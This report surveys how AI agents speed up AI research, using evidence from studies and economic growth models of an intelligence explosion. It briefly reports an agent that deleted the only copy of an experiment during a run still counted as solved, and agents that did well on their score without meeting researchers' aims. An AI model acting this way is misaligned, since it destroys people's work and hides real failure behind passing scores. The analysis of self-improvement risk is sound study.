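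Some newer architectures shrink the cache by using standard attention in only some of their layers. The other layers update a memory that stays the same size however long the context becomes. If three quarters of Qwen3-32B's layers worked this way, the cache for 100,000 tokens would shrink to about 6.6 GB, plus the fixed memory. But a fixed-size memory can't keep every detail. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next, which uses both kinds of layer, could add longer lists of numbers than larger models that used only standard attention. This is encouraging, but the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

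Developers can also store important information outside the context, so that it persists when the agent starts a new session. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) organises a long task around a record of its requirements, completed actions, files produced and facts discovered, with an independent check on each change. In Qwen3-32B, reading back a 2,000-token record would take only about 0.5 GB of cache. But the agent then depends on the record being accurate and complete. In Serval's experiment, the correct count came from a source that was always right, and real projects usually lack such a source.

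### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Reinforcement learning makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, so it can reward an agent for recovering from mistakes as well as for avoiding them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may be why thinking models didn't self-condition, because it directs them towards completing the task instead of continuing the pattern in their context. They also noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which could explain the result.

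Long tasks make this training harder. If a 500-step run ends with a single score, the score doesn't directly show which step caused a failure. *ReflectPO* (2026) compares branches of runs that had different outcomes and looks for situations the agent keeps returning to. It uses both signals to train the agent to notice and correct its errors.

Successful attempts also become rare as tasks get longer. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes half of 69-step tasks, but only about one in 1,060 693-step tasks. Nearly every attempt at the longer task receives the same score, so the agent has little to learn from in training. As agents become more reliable, longer tasks become usable for training, which can help agents finish even longer ones.

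Each round of this loop takes longer when the tasks are longer. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, it finishes an eight-minute task in two minutes and an eight-hour task in two hours. A laboratory that waited for every attempt to finish before updating the model could run 720 rounds a day with the short task, but only 12 with the long one. As with other experiments, more chips wouldn't shorten a round.

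### Extra computation at run time

Developers can improve a finished model's results by using more computing power on each task, for example by letting it think before it acts. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking counterpart, could add over 100. But the reasoning takes time to generate and fills up the context.

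Developers can also run an agent several times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 87.5%. The pattern METR found for GPT-5 implies a smaller gain. If the agent always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third and has a 50% chance on the rest, three attempts raise the share of tasks solved at least once from 50% to only 62.5%.

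The agent's user also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in agents' runs and used it to choose among attempts. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a text terminal. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs (75.6% to 78.0%), and BixBench, which tests biological data analysis (50.1% to 53.2%).

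### Unnoticed errors and the cost of checking

Rahman and colleagues also studied 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked any first mistake. Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Difficult tasks could cause some of this clustering, but Sinha and colleagues' experiment with invented histories shows that earlier errors can also cause later ones, at least in models that don't think.

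Whether an agent recovered from a mistake often depended on outside feedback. Software agents tended to miss their mistakes but recovered because the environment revealed the errors, while agents operating a computer more often noticed an error but remained stuck. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also finds that models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make the reasoning worse.

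An agent can pass the final test and still make a serious mistake along the way. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Such mistakes are hard to find afterwards. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in software and computer-use runs, and even the best model found it in fewer than a third of them. The models were less accurate on longer runs, where people would most need the help.

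Checks during a run can greatly reduce the work needed to finish a task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate, finishes every attempt without noticing its errors and starts again if the result is wrong. It needs two attempts on average for a task at its 50% horizon, and four for a task twice as long, with each attempt also taking twice as long. The table compares this agent with one that checks its work after every horizon-length part and repeats only the parts that fail. One unit is the work in a single attempt at a horizon-length task.

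| Task length, in 50% horizons | Average cost with one check at the end | Average cost with a check after each part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 16 |

These figures exclude the work of checking and the extra computation that attention needs as the context grows. Programming tasks have an advantage because software tests can check the work with little effort. For a research plan or a legal argument, an expert may have to judge each part, and if that takes longer than the agent's own work, the expert's time becomes the bottleneck.

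## From agents to faster AI research

Agents now do much of the AI research work that software can check within minutes, but little of the work that depends on an experienced researcher's judgement. Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves, which choose what to measure and what to publish.

### What agents do at each stage

| Stage | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
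| Choosing questions | Suggest ideas | Set priorities |
| Writing code | Write most of it | Specify the goal and review the result |
| Running experiments | Start, monitor and repair runs | Decide which runs are worth the computing power |
| Reading results | Analyse data and propose the next step | Decide which results to trust |
| Deciding what enters the next model | Supply tests and comparisons | Decide what to scale up, pause or release |

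Agents have gone furthest in coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

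Some of the extra code also does work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company had no plans to spend that long on the problem.

Anthropic tests its models on experiments with a fixed goal by giving each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training runs.

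OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company's computing power had grown too. Researchers post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. This suggests that agents remove some delays between experiments, a benefit that counting code would not measure.

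Interpreting results is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave other Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

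Those moments favoured the models because Anthropic had picked cases where the person's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a project contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment and these rates held, the judge would prefer the better model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 42% of the time. A researcher would still benefit from the model's advice, but only if they could tell when to take it.

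Agents do very little of the planning. OpenAI classified its agents' output by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish endorsed much of an outside assessment, which concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

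### What the totals measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a figure for the amount of research work that agents do. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Agent time is an input to research and includes hours spent on failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

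Agents also need supervision for longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

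Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead estimates how much of the company's research is automated. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

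This is closer to the automation share (f) in the growth models than a count of code is. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check individual tasks. Staff time is also an imperfect guide to importance, since choosing a research question might take 2% of a project's time and still determine whether the rest is useful.

### How gains shrink on the way to a better model

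Passthrough is the share of a gain at one stage that carries over to the next. Studies of software development suggest it can be low. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that code submissions per developer had reached 2.09 times the baseline. Someone still has to review those submissions before they enter a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September.

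If the last two figures applied to the same developers, the percentage gain in releases would be only a sixth of the percentage gain in activity. The gain in useful output could be larger than the gain in releases if developers now put more into each release, or smaller if the additional releases are less useful. Neither study measures AI research directly, but code for AI research has to pass through similar steps.

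Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before engineers add them to the codebase. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Automated review can therefore relieve only part of the bottleneck.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This speedup in model improvement is far smaller than the gains that staff report in their own work.

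| What changed at Anthropic | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Median staff estimate of own output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Average staff estimate with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 compared with before | 1.9 times |

The rows cover different periods, so they can't give an exact passthrough. Duplicated effort explains part of the gap. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.6, then twelve times the research effort makes progress only 4.4 times as fast. The rest may come from slow steps such as review, from experiments that wait for chips, or from staff overestimating their gains.

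The staff estimates are the weakest figures in the table. The 12-fold estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave the polls little weight because staff put little effort into answering them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

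Controlled trials probably err in the opposite direction and underestimate AI's effect. These trials have developers do some tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trials therefore miss some of the work where AI helps most.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration in benchmark scores to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. But METR considers the 80% very uncertain, and the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so the scores may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

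### Tests of whole research projects

A gain at one stage matters less if agents can carry out a whole project. In April 2026, Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings with each other.

The project had a clear score, which ran from 0% for the weak supervisor's own performance to 100% for the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

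If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent ten times as many hours on the problem. So the result is good evidence that agents can make sustained progress, but weaker evidence that they make more progress per hour than people. People also chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Kirgis and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with a different model on one of the papers ended similarly.

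The difference may be that Anthropic's agents could check their work more easily. They could test an idea, see whether the score rose and try again, so they could make progress without being good judges of research. The agents in the two case studies had to produce work that experts would accept, and they had no score they could use to check in advance whether it was good enough.

The comparison can't establish this, because the projects also differed in subject, models and computing power. A better test would give the same agents the same question twice, once with a score they could consult and once with only an expert's verdict at the end. Even with a checkable score, agents can do very well on the measure they receive and still fall short of what researchers wanted, as the poor transfer to larger models shows.

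Expert judges have sometimes accepted automated research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and passing review doesn't mean the paper helped anyone build a better model.

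### Why doing more tasks isn't enough

Even if agents could do most research tasks, they would still need enough computing power to do them all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore distinguishes capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do (the automation share f), and efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

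Jones's equation has no such distinction. It measures all research effort in a single unit, which implies that enough first-year students could match any leading researcher. Tadepalli instead splits research into many tasks and sets the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) below 1. Tadepalli also holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed, so only better software can add AI labour.

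The next table gives an invented example with 100 human researchers and σ at 0.5. AI labour is measured in the equivalent number of researchers.

| Change | Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 100 | 200 |
| Only capability improves | 90% | 100 | 200 |
| Only efficiency improves | 50% | 10,000 | 396 |
| Both improve | 90% | 10,000 | 5,525 |

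When only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same 100 units of AI labour would have to cover 90% of the work, so people keep doing some of the tasks that AI could do. When only efficiency improves, people still do half of the tasks, which keeps output below 400 however much AI labour there is.

With fixed chips and staff, progress keeps accelerating in the model only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

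efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

Efficiency returns are r, the returns to research, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns apply the same idea to the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output. They are the number of times that ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The smaller of these two returns eventually determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

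Unlike most earlier estimates, the conditions don't require AI to do all the research, only that the human-only share keeps shrinking fast enough.

### The estimates of 1.07 and 3.45

Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has doubled about 1.24 times a year since late 2022. Efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year, and dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 that the condition requires.

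The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ greatly. The first gets half the weight. It is based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other three measure training efficiency and get a sixth each.

| Estimate of efficiency progress | Gain per year | Efficiency returns if used alone |
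|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run models at a fixed science score | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

The first estimate measures the most relevant quantity but relies on a few models from between April 2024 and November 2025. The last estimate excludes improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, so it might become more relevant if companies could no longer enlarge their training runs.

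Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its 50% horizon and none that are longer. To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, Tadepalli uses the tasks in METR's set that have measured human times and assumes that the share of working hours spent on tasks above a given length falls by the same fraction each time that length doubles.

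On this estimate, every doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The calculation then runs as follows:

| Step | Doublings or halvings per year |
|---|---|
| Doublings of the time horizon since 2023 | 2.79 |
| Part due to better software (46%) | 1.28 |
| Halvings of the human-only share of tasks (× 1.31) | 1.67 |
| Doublings of the ceiling on research output (÷ 0.39, with σ at 0.61) | 4.28 |
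| Doublings of research staff | 1.24 |

Dividing 4.28 by 1.24 gives capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research effort would raise the ceiling on research output about 11-fold. Actual output would rise that much only if AI labour were plentiful.

This estimate depends on very few long tasks. Only 15 of METR's 96 measured tasks take people more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the curve to all tasks above one hour, capability returns would have been about 1.4, or about 0.5 if σ were also near zero. Case studies by Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that an agent able to finish the engineering may still fail to produce an acceptable result.

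Anthropic's index provides another rough check. It rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so the rest of the work shrank from 99% to 74%, a pace of about one halving a year. With Tadepalli's values for σ and staff growth, this gives capability returns of about 2.1. If only 46% of that progress came from software, the returns would fall to just under 1. The index uses a stricter standard than a 50% success rate and covers only a few months, but it makes the capability condition look less certain to hold than the estimate of 3.45 suggests.

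### What the 49% means

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew values for the inputs at random 200,000 times and calculated both ratios each time.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

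Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and that evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research.

It is somewhat more certain that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since efficiency returns were the smaller ratio in 80% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth accelerates. Growth never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the cost of running frontier models at a fixed level of performance would therefore improve the forecast more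 than better data on any other input.

The model leaves out several things that could change this conclusion. It uses chips only to run AI researchers, so experiments never wait for computing power, which may make acceleration look easier than it is. On the other hand, the model doesn't cover fully automated research. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency on that task, even though better choices might improve all the research that follows.

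The ratio of efficiency to staff growth also compares different periods, because the staff figures start in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate starts in 2024. Efficiency returns are only 7% above the threshold, so even a small mismatch could change whether they exceed it.

### Lossy or strong feedback

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes the current process as "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps build its successors but friction uses up part of each gain before it reaches the next model. According to a note by two METR researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, he reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth.

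Losses can compound quickly in a long chain. If 80% of each proportional gain passes from one stage to the next, only 41% remains after four stages. Growth would then accelerate by itself only if r were above about 2.4, roughly twice Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r for software.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists four sources of friction: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. The paper suggests that automation could still overcome them. It estimates that once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

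They also calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. This is a strong case for taking the possibility seriously, but they describe the evidence on compute as mixed and say they lack direct evidence on slow processes. The calculation also assumes that most of the losses Lambert has in mind don't occur.

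Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if AI never learned to choose good research questions. Most advances come from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and agents can do more and more of this work. People could then spend nearly all their time setting research directions, and each person would direct far more work.

That argument supports a large speed-up better than a lasting acceleration. By Amdahl's law, if setting directions takes 5% of a project's time, the project can become at most 20 times as fast, even if agents do the other 95% instantly. Anthropic's results on choosing the next step suggest that agents may eventually reduce that 5% too, although the test covered short detours, not the choice of a research programme.

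Recent evidence makes strong feedback somewhat more likely. Todd concluded earlier, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's later estimate of a near doubling at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with this. METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

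Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic determined in November that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, but based this on models it expects to build rather than those it has observed.

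A single doubling of the pace fits both views. Agents could have removed the easiest delays in research and produced a one-time gain, or the better models could now be producing another gain of similar size. The METR researchers think the most uncertain step in the loop is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as capabilities improve. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

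## Compute, data, money and safety pauses as shared limits

Training a model, testing new methods, running agents and teaching robots all need similar chips, and one company's budget often has to cover all four. A shortage of chips or money can therefore slow several drivers at once. A shortage of data can do the same, as can a safety problem that forces a laboratory to stop work.

### How AI companies use their computing power

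AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs for the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' research computing bills with the cost of those runs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
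| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies, disclosed their total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but OpenAI's total is an estimate. All the shares are estimates too, because Denain and Wu had to assume chip prices and how efficiently the companies used their chips. The remaining spending covers generating artificial training data and training models the companies never release, as well as experimental compute.

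These shares give only weak support to the idea that companies trailing the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if Denain and Wu leave out its video models.

Agents and experiments now use the same chips, but agents that need fewer chips can leave more for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips, and agents and experiments combine under the earlier rule with σ at 0.5. With 500 chips for each, research output is 500. If better software lets each chip run ten times as many agents, output rises to 909. Moving 260 chips from agents to experiments raises it to about 1,155. Even unlimited agents that needed almost no chips couldn't raise it above 2,000, because every experiment still needs chips.

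### Whether researchers can replace computing power

That example assumes a value for σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it. They first worked out the conditions under which the software loop would explode if AI could do all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed.

| σ between researchers and compute | What an explosion requires |
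|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 2, if researchers and compute have equal weight |
| Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

In the last case, even a fixed team of human researchers would make faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, compute almost certainly stops the software loop from exploding, although the loop can still speed up for a while.

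The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, that would suggest computing can replace researchers.

The first version of the calculation gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, halving the price of computing relative to wages leads a company to use six times as much computing per employee.

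The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Such experiments became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. For example, if the price of computing halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold, an experiment as large as those runs costs five times as much. Companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, which suggests that they couldn't replace these experiments with more staff. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

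Neither result is reliable. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. For the second version, Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-size experiments is the same every year, even though they wanted to measure the effect of changing that number. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

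Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs in 2024, not a third as much. The two studies may define the categories differently, and a wrong ratio wouldn't change the estimate of σ if it were equally wrong every year. But the discrepancy shows how little outsiders know about the most important variable. Allowing for errors in the data, the second version is also compatible with σ up to about 0.7, and how far a growth spurt could go depends heavily on whether σ is 0 or 0.7.

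### When small experiments are enough

If researchers can predict the result of a large training run from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand small experiments with the compute that one large run would use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on when small runs can predict large ones.

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, researchers took a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and replaced its newer features with older ones. Most features individually made training less than twice as efficient. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, an earlier architecture that reads text one piece at a time, made it only 7.9 times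 as efficient. Multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

With larger models, however, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the amount of computing used in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
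|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. Both gains depend on scale, so a lab with little computing power would have gained far less from the same discoveries. At the smallest scales, the decade's algorithmic progress might have been only about 20-fold.

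Small experiments therefore seem good enough for the many minor improvements that help equally at every scale, but they are a poor guide to the rare changes that matter most. A new architecture can look unimpressive, or even worse than the old one, until researchers train a large model with it, so researchers who could only run small experiments might miss an advance as important as the transformer.

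Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the 2023 figures from models with at most 29 million parameters, and better settings might have improved the LSTM's performance. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference in trends by 25%. But their study ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training, so the two changes' share of the gain could be different now.

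In July 2026, METR tested what happens when agents get a larger budget by having them speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept making progress at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each additional 1% of speed.

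This suggests that more AI labour can stop helping even when experiments are small and cheap. It doesn't measure σ, because the agents' budget covered their running costs and their experiments, and the published curve comes from a single run. A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of people to make this affordable, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

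### Better algorithms on a fixed number of chips

If better algorithms need more compute to be useful, automating research could produce better ideas than the available chips can use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capabilities equal training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. With compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

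They also explain why the real limit may be less strict. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers could instead look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as many university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

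Scale also complicates estimates of r, which depend on how fast efficiency grows. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but not at all when measured against a standard transformer. A forecaster who attributed the 63% to new discoveries would expect progress to continue on a fixed number of chips, even though all of the growth came from using more chips.

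### Time horizons if compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable agents. In its model, time horizons depend on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, so adding researchers makes no difference. Time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019. Under the model's assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute would therefore eventually halve the growth rate of time horizons.

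To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains shrank for the largest models. This may be because Llama's developers trained every size on the same amount of text. Adjusting for that improved the fit, but two families aren't enough to confirm the model.

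OpenAI's reported spending plans from 2025 implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. In a forecast based on those plans, AI reaches a 50% success rate on tasks that take people a month in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches an 80% success rate seven years later than the earlier trend would suggest.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them remains when the slowdown begins. If the doubling time then rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone four doublings away arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late.

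The forecast's dates already look too late, because it assumes that horizons double about every seven months, while Tadepalli's figure for the period since 2023 implies a doubling about every 4.3 months. If compute growth didn't speed up by a similar amount, the faster doubling also counts against the model's main claim that horizons and compute grow in fixed proportion.

AI agents that do research could also soften the slowdown. Suppose r is 1 and research depends equally on labour and experimental compute, with labour growing as fast as compute did before the slowdown. Halving the growth rate of compute would then reduce the growth of time horizons by about 38% instead of 50%. If agents made research labour grow much faster than before, the reduction would be even smaller, provided σ is close to 1.

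### Data for language models and agents

The Llama models also show why more compute helps less without more data. Developers usually increase model size and training data at the same rate. Training compute is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together, so 100 times the compute requires ten times the data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. To keep up, the amount of data would have to double about every year, and people don't write new text nearly that fast.

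Better algorithms might make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Ho and colleagues (2024) that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data, because it helps models learn more from each piece of text. If the amount models learned from the same text doubled every year, developers could keep up the pace without any new text.

But this argument depends on what caused the measured progress. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of it came from better data. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers have since drawn on far more of the web and used trained models to select the most useful pages. Epoch AI also thinks better data might explain most of the progress in software. If so, the measured progress doesn't show that algorithms can replace data. The gain from filtering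 the web may also be one that developers can make only once.

Comparisons of datasets suggest that data explains a smaller part of the efficiency gains. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one large study claimed a tenfold efficiency gain from its new dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Measured in doublings, a tenfold gain would be about a quarter of the 22,000-fold total. Data could explain a larger share in recent years, after many of the large architectural gains had already happened.

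Agents need a different kind of data, mainly practice tasks and records of successful attempts. Developers can produce much of it by letting agents try a task many times and keeping the attempts that pass an automatic check. Compute and the number of people who can design good tasks then limit the supply of this data. AI may be able to help design the tasks, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues think this data could be easier to expand than web text.

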